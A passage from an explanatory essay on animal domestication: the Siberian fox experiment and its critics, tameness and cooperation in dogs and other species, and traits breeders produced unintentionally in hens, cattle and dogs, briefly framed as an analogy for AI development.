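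They argue that a trait belongs to the syndrome only if it appears or spreads quickly once selection for tameness begins, becomes more common in the selected population, and occurs more often in the tamer individuals of that population. They checked foxes and seven other mammals and found no species that met all these conditions. In the foxes, the last condition was untested rather than disproved, because nobody had published data on whether foxes with white patches were tamer than those without.

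Some of Trut's other findings are also disputed. She reported that the tame foxes had shorter, wider snouts and, on average, one more pup per litter. Lord and colleagues cite measurements in which skull shape did not distinguish the tame foxes, and a study that found no increase in fertility. Both sides agree that some tame vixens mated outside the normal season and that none of the resulting pups survived. Reduced fear alone may explain the longer season, because chronic stress suppresses breeding in captive animals.

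Defenders of the syndrome replied within a year. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, judged the evaluation inadequate, and Trut and her colleagues also objected. Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020) answered them in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al*, calling the syndrome an attractive hypothesis in need of evidence. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, argued that the conditions were too strict and excluded traits that nearly all domestic animals share. They defended a small core of changes in behaviour, body size, brain size and colour, but conceded that there was little evidence that these were caused by pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits.

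That concession matters more for Belyaev's theory than the disagreement does. If the core traits have separate genetic causes, they may tend to occur together because conditions on farms and in villages favour each of them, and selecting for tameness alone need not produce the rest. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson dispute even the core traits. For instance, domestic horses have smaller brains than Przewalski's horses, but Przewalski's horses turned out to be feral descendants of early domestic ones. Lord and her colleagues accept increased tameness as the one shared trait, partly because people would hardly call a species domesticated without it.

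Another problem with the neural-crest hypothesis is that it predicts that appearance and behaviour will be linked within populations. In crosses of tame and aggressive rats, white spotting and tameness were not inherited together, and a large study of dog breeds did not find the predicted association either. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) rejects both tameness and the neural crest as the common cause, and instead attributes the syndrome to the ways life with people disrupts normal mating and reproduction. Trut's evidence supports an embryonic delay as the cause of the foxes' white star, but nobody has shown that this delay makes foxes tame.

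### Rats, otters, mink, junglefowl and mice

Similar selection in other animals can test whether the fox results were peculiar to one Canadian stock. Belyaev's institute bred grey rats in two lines, one for tameness and one for aggression towards people. Lord and colleagues report significant changes in behaviour within 13 generations. The original rats were caught in the wild, although they had lived close to humans. Only 14 per cent of those caught left offspring that reached adulthood, so captivity had selected strongly before anyone scored a rat.

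The team caught 50 river otters, and eight with weak defensive behaviour contributed to the next generation. The researchers eventually abandoned the project because so few of the otters would breed.

Trut's group also studied domestication in American mink. Researchers in Denmark bred separate lines of farm mink for confident and fearful reactions to people. The lines diverged within about ten generations, and the fearful mink were also more wary of unfamiliar objects, so selection had changed more than their reactions to people. Per Jensen's group at Linköping University in Sweden selected red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, for high or low fear of people. After five generations, the low-fear birds had smaller brains relative to their bodies than the high-fear birds. Belyaev's theory predicts such side effects, but his foxes showed no reduction in brain size.

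These projects do not all select for the same thing. *Shared reproductive disruption* lists the definitions of tameness in use, which include reduced fear of humans, a lack of aggressive and defensive reactions, and a weaker response to stress in general. An animal might meet any of these definitions just by staying still when a hand approaches.

Tsuyoshi Koide's group at Japan's National Institute of Genetics distinguished two kinds of tameness in mice. Active tameness is the motivation to approach a person, and passive tameness is the reluctance to avoid one. To measure active tameness, the researchers rested a hand in the enclosure and timed how long the mouse spent near it or touching it. To measure passive tameness, they followed the mouse with the hand and recorded whether it tolerated contact or ran. Laboratory strains, which descend from generations of mice that people handled, scored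 much higher than wild strains on tolerating the hand, but the two groups did not clearly differ on approaching it. Domestication had apparently increased the laboratory mice's passive tameness without much changing their active tameness.

The group then crossed eight wild strains of mice and selected their descendants for approaching a human hand. Over 12 generations, the time these mice spent in contact with the hand rose relative to control lines. The researchers later checked the mice for the domestication syndrome and found greater sociability but no sign of the syndrome's physical traits.

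Tolerating people and seeking them out are therefore at least two traits, and a breeder can change them separately. The fox scale combines them, measuring tolerance in the step from Class III to Class II and approach in the steps above it. When the Siberian team added the elite class and bred from the foxes in it, they began to select mainly for approach. If they had stopped at Class II, they might have produced foxes that were easy to handle but had no interest in people.

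### How fast the foxes changed

Captivity and fur breeders had probably removed many of the most fearful and savage foxes before the experiment began in 1959. Lord and colleagues compare the experiment to breeding a working line of dogs from parents that already show the desired behaviour. In one study of nervousness, this kind of breeding changed a line within three generations. The founding foxes were not wild, and most foxes in the tenth generation were not elite, so it is wrong to describe the experiment as "ten generations from wild to tame".

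The elite shares also give a rough estimate of how fast the foxes became friendlier, assuming that friendliness follows a bell curve of constant width and that the testers never changed the threshold for an elite fox. The average pup was then 2.05 standard deviations below the threshold in generation 6, when 2 per cent of pups passed; 0.92 below in generation 10, when 18 per cent passed; and 0.39 below in generation 20, when 35 per cent passed. The average therefore rose by about 0.28 standard deviations per generation between generations 6 and 10, but by only about 0.05 per generation over the next ten. After generation 20, it rose by between 0.06 and 0.12 per generation.

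With Trut's figures for heritability and strictness, the breeder's equation predicted 0.5 to 0.6. There are several possible reasons for the shortfall. The strict fractions she gives are from the 1990s, and earlier selection may have been looser. The team also brought in ordinary farm foxes to limit inbreeding, which would have lowered the average. The heritability she measured was for defensive behaviour, and friendliness may be less heritable. Testers may have scored more harshly as they got used to tamer foxes, in which case the true gain was larger. The estimate also leaves out the first six generations, when progress may have been fastest. Even so, the later rate is no higher than some that biologists have measured in wild plants, and raising the share of elite foxes from 18 to 75 per cent took about thirty years of steady work.

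The central result withstands all of this. Breeders selected foxes only on their response to a person and produced a large, heritable change in that response within a human working life. Selecting for the opposite response in similar stock moved the behaviour the other way. Lord and colleagues criticise the experiment but still call it a powerful study of behavioural genetics, and the method has also worked in rats, mink, junglefowl and mice. It requires animals that will breed in captivity and that already vary in the trait being selected. The island's fur farmers had spent decades obtaining such foxes before Belyaev began, and nobody had done the same for the otters.

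## How deliberately dogs and livestock were bred to cooperate

The Siberian foxes changed quickly because their breeders selected strictly for one trait. Dogs work willingly with people, but for most of their history nobody seems to have bred them to a plan. Wolves probably became dogs over thousands of years, through natural selection and people keeping the animals they liked. Planned breeding for cooperation came much later, and its clearest examples are service dogs and beef cattle.

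### How wolves became dogs

Dogs descend from grey wolves and were the first animals people domesticated. According to *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, this happened towards the end of the last Ice Age, but nobody knows where it happened or which people took part. The oldest remains that probably belong to dogs are 14,000 to 17,000 years old and come from Europe, yet dogs are genetically closer to the wolves of eastern Eurasia. *Living Technology*, a paper on the emergence of sled dogs, cites genetic estimates that the ancestors of dogs split from other wolves between 20,000 and 40,000 years ago. The split may be much older than domestication, because wolf populations can separate without human involvement.

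According to one account, wolves that were less afraid of people fed on scraps around camps and so left more pups, and the wolves near camps grew tamer over the generations. *Gray wolves in an anthropogenic context on a small island* calls this the commensal pathway, in which wolves in effect tamed themselves. Nobody chose which wolves bred, so this would have been natural selection in surroundings that people had made, as with house mice. This account works only if Ice Age camps left enough food to support wolves, which is hard to establish for hunters who moved often.

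In another account, people adopted wolf pups. Wolves reared by hand from a very early age can grow up tame. But domestication would have followed only if some of them stayed and bred near people and the calmer ones left more young, perhaps because people killed or drove off those that bit. Archaeologists have found the remains of two animals with grey wolf ancestry at a human site on a small Baltic island. The animals were small and had eaten a lot of food from the sea, which suggests that people kept them, though other explanations are possible. They lived between 3,000 and 5,000 years ago, thousands of years after dogs first appeared, so they show at most that prehistoric people could keep wolves.

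A third possibility is that people favoured less aggressive wolves because they wanted help with hunting. *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* finds significant evidence for this from about 15,000 years ago onwards. The case is weaker for earlier times, when hunters killed prey outright and had less need of an animal to track or retrieve it. The paper instead simulates a population of individual wolves, in which dogs evolve because some wolves are better than others at surviving and finding mates. The simulation can show only that dogs could have evolved this way.

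People had a purpose from the start only in the hunting account, and even there they need not have planned matings. A hunter who fed his most useful wolf and chased off the others would have been practising what Darwin called unconscious selection.

### Thousands of years before modern breeds

*Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (Morrill, Hekman and colleagues, 2022) reports little evidence that anyone bred dogs intentionally until about 2,000 years ago. Modern breeds, with their closed pedigrees and standards of appearance, are less than 160 years old, or 50 to 80 dog generations. Dogs became genetically distinct from wolves at least 15,000 years ago, which is at least 5,000 generations at the same pace. Modern breeds therefore account for about 1 per cent of the history of dogs.

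People may have planned dog breeding earlier than the surviving evidence shows, since a hunter could find a mate for a good dog without leaving any trace. Before the nineteenth century people selected dogs mainly for work such as hunting, guarding and herding, and some of those people surely had a result in mind. But *Living Technology* notes a long gap between the origin of dogs and the first evidence of specialised working dogs.

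Much of the variety among dogs is older than Victorian dog shows, so it does not prove that breeding was planned. Evin and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence and diversification of dog morphology*, measured the size and shape of 643 dog and wolf skulls from the past 50,000 years. A distinctly dog-like skull first appeared about 11,000 years ago. Scientific American reports that the early dogs already had half the diversity of modern ones, although none had a face as flat as a bulldog's or a snout as long as a borzoi's. According to The Past's *Science Notes*, skulls were detectably smaller by 9,700 to 8,700 years ago, and a wider range of shapes appeared about 1,500 years later.

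Greger Larson, the study's senior author, told the University of Exeter that this early variety reflects both natural ecological pressures and living alongside people. The skulls show that dogs can become very diverse without kennel clubs, so diversity alone is weak evidence of a breeding plan. We can't tell from skulls how the dogs behaved or whether anybody chose their parents.

How quickly behaviour changed is harder to judge. Early dogs may have lost their fear of people as quickly as the foxes did, but the archaeological dates also allow for a slower change.

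### Dog puppies and wolf puppies

Dog puppies respond to people differently from wolf puppies. Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Dogs*, tested 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies between 5 and 18 weeks old. The wolves had far more human company. From 10 or 11 days old, they spent at least 12 hours a day with carers who fed them by hand and slept beside them. The dog puppies stayed with their mothers until they were about six weeks old and met people mainly during routine care. The team tested most of the dog puppies before they went to live with families.

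In a test of temperament, the puppies could approach a person or an object to get food. The odds that a dog puppy would touch a stranger were about 30 times the odds for a wolf puppy, with an uncertainty range of 14 to 74. For example, if a wolf puppy touched the stranger in half of its trials, a dog puppy would do so in about 97 per cent. The odds for dog puppies were only about 5 times as high with a familiar person and about twice as high with an unfamiliar toy, so general boldness does not explain the difference with strangers.

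The experimenter then hid food in one of two bowls and either pointed to the correct bowl or placed a wooden block beside it. A puppy choosing at random would be right half the time. In a separate test, the team gave the puppies a container they could no longer open and measured how long they looked at the person nearby.

| Measure | Dog puppies | Wolf puppies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices after pointing | 78% | 62% |
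| Correct choices with the block | 78% | 57% |
| Individuals clearly better than chance | 17 of 31 | 0 of 26 |
| Average eye contact in a 30-second trial | 4.1 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

As a group, the wolves did better than chance when the experimenter pointed, but not clearly better when she used the block. Dogs and wolves did about equally well at remembering where food was and at walking around a transparent barrier to reach it. Older puppies were no better than younger ones at using the gestures, and neither species improved during the test, so the dogs probably had not learned the skill through long practice.

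All the dogs were retrievers from lines bred for assistance work, so the comparison combines the effects of ancient domestication with those of modern breeding for work with people. Modern breeding can't be the whole explanation, because Salomons and colleagues cite research in which the puppies of free-ranging dogs also used human gestures on their first attempt.

Experience also affects how well animals follow human signals. *The Indispensable Dog* reports that dogs that don't live as pets are less successful at following a pointing hand, while some hand-reared wolves can do it. In *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, eight-week-old wolves struggled and bit more than dogs but did as well on a simple pointing task. At four months, the dogs did much better than the wolves when the experimenter pointed briefly and from farther away. Domestication seems to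 have reduced how much human contact an animal needs before it will use human signals.

### Whether breeders could improve the skill

*Early-emerging and highly heritable sensitivity to human communication in dogs* (Bray, Gnanadesikan and colleagues, 2021) examines whether dogs still vary genetically in this skill, which a difference between dogs and wolves does not show. The researchers studied 375 puppies from Canine Companions, an American organisation that breeds service dogs, and used their pedigrees to separate the effect of ancestry from those of breed, sex, age and where a puppy grew up. Smithsonian Magazine reports that genes accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in following a pointing hand and in looking at a person's face. Axios' *Dogs understand social cues from early age, study finds* (2021) adds that the tendency to approach the experimenter and the ability to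 use a marker were less heritable.

With a heritability of 0.4, breeding only from the best fifth of puppies should raise the average for this kind of responsiveness by 1.40 × 0.4 = 0.56 standard deviations in one generation, which is about the rate calculated for tameness in foxes.

Zachary Silver, a Yale researcher, told Axios that the results suggested people actively selected for this ability early in domestication. Heritability is poor evidence of such selection, because strong past selection would tend to reduce heritability, and a skill that nobody had selected for could be just as heritable.

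Researchers also dispute what the puppies inherit. Cimarelli and Range (2022), in *Is dogs’ heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, point out that the tests had no control conditions, so the results can't separate a special sensitivity to human communication from something more general, such as attentiveness or interest in food. A breeder who selected the puppies that did best would still get better scores, but might be improving a trait other than the intended one.

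### Cooperation or deference

In *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation*, Friederike Range and Zsófia Virányi (2015) doubt that dogs became more cooperative than wolves. Wolves raise pups, hunt and defend territory together, so they already need to watch one another closely and tolerate others near food. Range and Virányi propose that dogs' cooperation with people builds on these abilities, and that dogs mainly had to lose their fear of people more easily than wolves do.

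Researchers at the Wolf Science Center in Austria compare dogs and wolves that have been raised in the same way. In one experiment, an animal watched a familiar person hide a dead chick in one of three places. Both species found the food more often after watching the person hide it than when it had been hidden beforehand. They also behaved differently when the person only pretended to hide a chick, so the wolves were paying attention to details of what the person did.

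A later experiment, *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* (Range, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, 2019), gave 15 wolves and 12 dogs a task that needed a human partner. A loose rope ran through a tray of food, and the tray moved only if the animal and the person pulled the two ends at the same time. If one pulled alone, the rope came out. The person did not speak, look or gesture, so the animal had to do the coordinating.

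Wolves succeeded in 61.5 per cent of trials and dogs in 49 per cent, but species made very little difference once the analysis accounted for practice and earlier success. Wolves and dogs differed clearly in how they behaved when the person arrived first and took the end the animal preferred. Fourteen of the 15 wolves stole the person's rope at least once, compared with 2 of the 12 dogs. When there were two trays to empty, wolves led the way to the second in 60 per cent of trials and dogs in 35 per cent. Range and colleagues infer that domestication favoured dogs that gave way to people, which would have reduced fights over food and made it safer to live and work together.

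Dogs might follow people because they want company rather than because they defer to them. The two motives often produce the same behaviour, so Capitain, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2026), in *Deference or sociability?*, staged a mild conflict to distinguish them. A trainer who had a close bond with the animal pulled against it in a tug of war over food while protesting loudly. A deferential animal should back off, while one that mainly wants company should be largely unaffected. The results for 11 dogs and 12 wolves were mixed. The dogs pulled less vigorously than the wolves during the conflict but came to the apparatus sooner. Capitain and colleagues suggest that the dogs were torn between a task they had been trained to do and a person telling them to stop.

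These studies are small and used wolves that were unusually accustomed to people, but they weaken the case that breeders created cooperation. Dogs may have inherited much of it from wolves, as the foxes inherited some of their tolerance from the Prince Edward Island stock. The biggest change may be in who gives way in a conflict, which bears on whether a tame animal counts as aligned.

### How much breed predicts

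People have closely controlled the breeding of pedigree dogs since the nineteenth century. If they had bred for temperament as strictly as for looks, a dog's breed should be a good guide to its behaviour. Two large studies appear to disagree about whether it is.

*Highly heritable and functionally relevant breed differences in dog behaviour* (MacLean, Snyder-Mackler and colleagues, 2019) combined owners' reports on about 14,000 dogs with DNA from other dogs of the same breeds. Its estimates of heritability across breeds averaged 0.51 for 14 traits, about five times the estimates from studies within breeds. The estimates were 0.73 for trainability, 0.68 for aggression towards strangers and 0.62 for chasing. The breeds differed more than chance would explain, and MacLean and colleagues suggest that people selected for the most heritable of these traits when they formed modern breeds.

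Morrill and colleagues surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs, about half of them purebred, and sequenced DNA from 2,155. Among the purebred dogs, breed explained an average of 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour between individuals, ranging from 3 to 25 per cent depending on the trait. Breed best predicted traits such as biddability, or how readily a dog responds to direction. Based on owners' answers, 40 per cent of golden retrievers were in the most sociable quarter of all dogs, compared with 22 per cent of mixed-breed dogs.

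Both findings can be right because they describe different things. MacLean and colleagues had no DNA from the dogs whose owners answered the questions, so they used genetic data typical of each dog's breed. Their figure reflects how closely behaviour follows genetic similarity between breeds. They distinguish it from ordinary heritability because breeds do not interbreed freely. Morrill and colleagues measured how much of the behavioural variation among individual pets lies between breeds.

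Breeds can differ clearly in trainability while individual dogs remain hard to predict. Suppose breed accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in trainability. If trainability has a standard deviation of 1 across all dogs, breed averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, because 0.3² = 0.09. Suppose also that one breed averages 0.3 above the overall mean and another averages 0.3 below it. A random dog from the more trainable breed would outscore a random dog from the other only about two times in three. But with 25 dogs sampled from each breed, the more trainable breed would have the higher average about 99 times in 100.

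Owners' expectations may also bias their answers. Morrill and colleagues reduced this problem by studying mixed-breed dogs, because people are bad at guessing their ancestry. Dogs with more border collie ancestry were more biddable, which fits the breed's reputation. Labrador ancestry had no clear effect on sociability, although owners of purebred Labradors rate them as especially sociable. That reputation may come more from upbringing or owners' beliefs than from genes.

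Morrill and colleagues found that breed explained about five times as much of the variation in dogs' breed-characteristic physical traits as in their behaviour. Breeds also differed unusually strongly in stretches of DNA linked to appearance, but not in those linked to behaviour. They conclude that modern breeders selected mainly for looks and that most characteristic behaviours are much older. Some of these behaviours still match the work a breed's ancestors did. Dobos and Pongrácz (2024) report in *You talkin’ to me?* that breeds developed to work closely with people learn more effectively from a human demonstrator.

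These findings do not show that selecting dogs for behaviour fails. Jessica Hekman, the second author of the Morrill study, notes in *Breed, Behavior, and Mutt Genomics* that a Labrador may come from a line bred for field work, shows, assistance or life as a pet. The survey counted all of them as Labradors, so it could not detect what careful breeding had achieved within one line.

### Dogs bred for service

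Schools that train dogs for blind or disabled people have a stronger reason than most breeders to select for behaviour. Many guide-dog schools keep their own breeding stock and choose parents partly by temperament. They follow each puppy through rearing and training, so they can see how a mating turned out. Canine Companions does the same for service dogs, which help people with other disabilities. These programmes deliberately select for cooperation, breeding dogs for a defined job and testing them for it at the end of training.

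Many dogs bred to be service dogs do not qualify. Emily Bray told the American Kennel Club that "probably only 50 to 60 percent" of the Canine Companions puppies would succeed, even though all of them came from parents chosen for this work and people then spent many months raising and training them.

A cooperative dog can still fail, because schools reject dogs for bad hips or skin disease as well as for being nervous in traffic or easily distracted. A working dog has to meet every requirement. If there were five independent requirements and 90 per cent of dogs met each one, only 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, would meet them all. A pass rate near one half is therefore compatible with successful selection on each trait. At that rate, schools still have to test every dog and cannot rely on its pedigree.

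Better predictions of which dogs will succeed in service work might raise the success rate. Evan MacLean, in *Puppies are wired to communicate with people, study shows* (2021), explains that dogs that succeed tend to respond to people differently from those that fail. If researchers could find a genetic basis for this difference, service-dog schools might identify promising litters before birth, though MacLean considers that a long way off.

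### Docility in cattle

Livestock breeders usually need less cooperation from their animals than dog breeders do. People must be able to move, examine and treat a cow without getting hurt, but it does not have to follow a pointing hand. Many beef producers therefore score docility while an animal stands in a chute, a narrow stall that restrains it. On the scale of the Beef Improvement Federation, an American organisation that sets standards for evaluating cattle, 1 means docile and 6 means very aggressive. Breed associations combine an animal's score with those of its relatives to predict the temperament of its calves. Buyers can then compare bulls on predicted temperament, as they do on growth.

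Estimates of heritability depend on the breed and the scoring method, but many lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose the heritability is 0.3 and a breeder keeps the calmest twentieth of the bulls and the calmest half of the heifers. The average selection intensity is then (2.06 + 0.80) / 2 = 1.43, and the expected response is:

R = 1.43 × 0.3 × σ ≈ 0.43σ

A generation of beef cattle takes about five years, so this is less than 0.09 standard deviations per year, about a sixth of the rate expected for the foxes. Real herds usually change more slowly, because breeders also select for growth, fertility and easy calving. Even so, North American breeders of Limousin cattle, which had a reputation for being difficult to handle, were scoring docility by the 1990s, and the breed's average docility has since improved.

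The chute score tests passive tameness, as the term is used in the mouse experiments. A calf rigid with fear may score as well as a calm one, so some producers also time each animal's exit from the chute, since frightened animals tend to rush out.

Other cattle breeders have selected for the opposite temperament. Ranchers who supply Spanish bullrings test young cows by letting them charge a rider armed with a lance, and breed from those that keep attacking. They also want aggression that a bullfighter can direct, so they prefer animals that follow the cape and not the person holding it.

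## Traits breeders got without selecting for them

Cattle breeders who score docility tend to get calmer cattle. But breeders with a clear target have also produced animals that injure one another, go lame or cannot breathe properly. These failures matter because comparing AI developers to breeders assumes that developers have a breeder's foresight. Some of the failures were correlated responses, in which selecting for one trait changed another that was genetically or physically linked to it. Others arose because animals scored better by harming their neighbours, or because people chose animals for their looks.

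### Hens that injured their cage-mates

Laying hens in shared cages sometimes peck out one another's feathers, and some wound or kill their cage-mates. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain how breeders can make this worse by breeding from the best individual hens. A hen may thrive partly because she is aggressive, and the damage appears only in her cage-mates' records. If she is chosen for breeding, her daughters inherit the aggression and share cages with other aggressive hens, so survival can fall even when the breeder is selecting for it.

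*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that selected whole families instead. The experiment began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Hens with the same father lived together, nine to a cage, and Muir kept or rejected each family by how the group performed.

| Yearly result | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
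| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. The hens laid more eggs mostly because they lived longer, since survival doubled while the rate of laying rose by less than a third. If each hen's risk of dying follows a bell curve, the fall in deaths is about 0.46 standard deviations per generation, not far below the rate that the breeder's equation predicted for the Siberian foxes.

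Muir also kept an unselected control line, housed one hen to a cage. Their mortality was 9.1 per cent, which is roughly the death rate for hens with no cage-mates to attack them. By the sixth generation, the selected hens were doing as well in shared cages as the control hens did alone, and Muir concluded that farmers might no longer need to trim the beaks of such birds.

The control can't show whether some change on the farm also made the shared cages safer between the second and sixth generations. That is plausible, because in a later experiment Ellen and colleagues found that survival among hens of the same generation differed by 20 per cent between two locations. The seventh generation provides better evidence of a genetic change. The researchers put the selected, control and commercial lines in shared cages, and the selected hens had clearly better plumage than the other two lines.

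### Why choosing whole families worked

Ellen and colleagues divide the effect of a hen's genes into two parts. The direct effect, A_D, is the effect on her own record, and the social effect, A_S, is the effect on the record of each cage-mate. In a cage of n hens, her total breeding value is:

TBV = A_D + (n − 1)A_S

Suppose a hen's genes add 10 eggs a year to her own output but reduce the output of each of her eight cage-mates by 2. Her total breeding value is 10 − 16 = −6. A breeder who compares individual hens sees the 10 extra eggs and keeps her. If all nine hens in the cage had the same genes, each would lay 6 fewer eggs a year, so a breeder who compares cage averages would reject the whole cage. Real sisters share only some of their genes, which weakens this effect but does not reverse it.

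Ellen and colleagues used genetic estimates from real flocks to calculate how many days one generation of selection would add to or subtract from average survival. The strength of selection is the same throughout the table.

| Hens and method | Unrelated cage-mates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbred, best individuals | −8.1 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
| Crossbred, best groups | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |
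| Purebred, best individuals | +9.7 | +12.6 | +15.5 |
| Purebred, best groups | +9.6 | +16.1 | +22.1 |

Selecting individual hens for long life backfires only among crossbreds with unrelated cage-mates. In the crossbreds, genes for a long life tended to shorten the lives of other hens, which the purebred estimates did not show. In farmed mink, by contrast, animals with a genetic tendency to bite others also tend to get bitten, so a breeder who chose mink with few wounds would probably reduce biting without having to select groups.

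Family selection also gives the breeder more heritable variation to select on. Conventional estimates attribute 5 to 10 per cent of the variation in hens' survival to genes. Including the hens' effects on one another raises the equivalent figure to 15 to 26 per cent, which helps explain why Muir's line changed so fast.

*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) tested the importance of family groups more directly. The researchers selected quail for weight and survival in two populations, one housed with relatives and the other in random groups. Weight rose ten times as fast in the family groups, and 6.6 per cent of those birds died, compared with 8.5 per cent of the others. According to *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, the two populations differed only in how the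 researchers assigned birds to cages.

The method doesn't require anyone to record which bird attacked which, and it can also change behaviour that nobody measured. Ellen and colleagues describe hens that breeders selected for the survival of their caged relatives, and these hens also became less fearful. In another experiment, researchers selected pigs for their genetic effect on pen-mates' growth. After one generation, growth had not changed, but the pigs bit one another less.

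### Costs that came with the wanted trait

Sometimes the breeder measures the right trait and gets it, but the animal's body cannot support it. Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, grow much faster now than they did in the 1960s. *Welfare of broilers on farm* (2023) attributes this mainly to genetics and describes the consequences. The breast muscle has grown out of proportion to the rest of the bird, the legs struggle to carry the weight, and many birds spend most of their time sitting. Heart disease is another consequence of rapid growth.

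*Slow and steady wins the race* (2020) cites surveys that scored how chickens walk on a scale from 0, for a perfect gait, to 5. Birds that score 3 or more are probably in pain. They made up 30 per cent of a Danish survey and 57 per cent of a survey covering the Netherlands, Britain, Belgium and Italy. Most of these figures were at least nine years old in 2020, so they may not describe current flocks.

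Much of the calving difficulty in double-muscled cattle comes from a single gene, myostatin, which normally limits muscle growth. A mutation that disables it gives the animal unusually heavy shoulders and hindquarters, but also makes calves heavier and the mother's pelvis narrower. *Double Muscling in Cattle* (2012) reports that Belgian Blue calves can weigh up to 50 kilograms at birth. A Belgian Blue cow's first calf averages 9 per cent of her weight, compared with 7.5 per cent for a Holstein dairy cow. Vets therefore deliver most Belgian Blue calves by planned caesarean.

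According to *A Review of Selected Genes with Known Effects on Performance and Health*, animals with two copies of the mutation have up to 20 per cent more calving difficulty than other breeds, while animals with one copy gain muscle without this problem. A breeder who keeps only the most muscular animals will favour those with two copies. *Genetic Variations and Haplotypic Diversity in the Myostatin Gene* concludes that long selection for muscle favoured these animals in the Belgian Blue until every animal in the breed carried the mutation.

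Pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs have short skulls that crowd the soft tissue of the nose and throat. This causes brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), which makes breathing noisy and difficult, disturbs sleep and leaves dogs vulnerable to heatstroke. *Selective attraction to shorter muzzles in dogs* (Bognár, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only about 10 per cent of dogs with extremely short skulls are free of BOAS. These dogs also tend to have eye injuries, crowded teeth and difficult births.

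Veterinary care removes much of the limit natural selection would place on such extremes. Bognár and colleagues point out that surgery extends the lives of flat-faced dogs, while artificial insemination and caesareans allow them to breed. Planned caesareans also allow Belgian Blue cattle to breed. Breeders can then keep selecting for a trait long after it would have made it hard for unassisted animals to survive or breed.

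### Faces that appeal to people

People may also favour a trait because they like it, whether or not it makes the animal better at its job. A small muscle that raises a dog's inner eyebrow became a popular example. The movement makes the dog's eyes look larger and more like an infant's, and it resembles an expression people make when they are sad.

For *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (2019), Kaminski, Waller and colleagues dissected the heads of six dogs and four wolves. The dogs generally had a distinct muscle where the wolves had only a tendon or a few fibres. The team also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each while a stranger stood nearby. The median dog raised its inner eyebrows 10 times and the median wolf twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements. The researchers proposed that people had favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows,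 probably without realising it.

Earlier evidence suggested that this preference still affects dogs' prospects. In *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013) filmed 29 dogs in British shelters and recorded how long each waited for a home. They excluded two dogs with unusually long waits from the analysis. They estimated that a dog that raised its eyebrows five times in two minutes would wait 50 days on average, and one that did so 15 times would wait 28. They note that brow-raising may have nothing to do with being a good pet. Dogs that wagged their tails more waited longer, although people usually take wagging as a sign of friendliness. But the study tested 12 possible predictors, and none remained statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Dogs that find homes sooner also don't necessarily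 have more puppies, especially if shelters sterilise them.

Later dissections cast doubt on the idea that domestication produced the muscle dogs use to make "puppy dog eyes". Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, found it well developed in all ten coyotes they examined. de Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domestication*, found it in all 12 animals they dissected from four South American species, whose lineage split from that of wolves and dogs 9 to 10 million years ago. But Sexton, Diogo and colleagues (2024), in *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids*, could not identify a distinct muscle in the red and grey foxes they examined. The simplest explanation is that dogs inherited the muscle from a distant ancestor and grey wolves largely lost it.

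People could still have favoured dogs that used the eyebrow muscle more, but its purpose is uncertain. *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs* (2017) reports that dogs raised their eyebrows more when a person faced them. *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication* (Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues, 2021) instead links the expression to dogs moving their eyes, and Cunningham and colleagues add that the dogs in that experiment made it more often when no person was present. The muscle is therefore weak evidence that human taste reshaped dogs. If people did select for it, they probably didn't notice, and it does no known harm for breeders to correct.

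Breeders select openly for flat faces, and muzzles have become shorter within some breeds. Bognár and colleagues compare this to a runaway process, in which a preference for infant-like faces leads to ever more extreme ones. The preference may not apply equally to all pets. *Are Brachycephalic Dogs Really Cute?* (2023) cites one survey in which people preferred mildly flat-faced rabbits and another in which preferences for cats varied with culture and experience. Fashion and status may also affect which dogs people buy.

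Whether flat faces defeat the purpose of breeding a pet depends on what the buyer wants. *Italians Can Resist Everything, Except Flat-Faced Dogs!* (2025) reports that 52.5 per cent of surveyed owners of flat-faced dogs said their dog behaved better than they had expected. Those dogs seem to succeed as companions, and the dogs suffer most of the harm. But selection for looks may have made dogs harder to understand. In *Domestication constrains the ability of dogs to convey emotions via facial expressions* (2024), Hobkirk and Twiss distinguished nine emotional states in wolves from their facial movements, but were much less successful with dogs.

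### How long correction took

Breeders and farmers knew about harmful pecking in hens well before they had a genetic remedy. Ellen and colleagues cite a 1975 report on cannibalism in a caged flock, published seven years before Muir's experiment began. Farmers commonly trimmed beaks, which limits the injuries but leaves the tendency to peck. Muir's line improved within a few generations, but commercial breeding was slower to follow.

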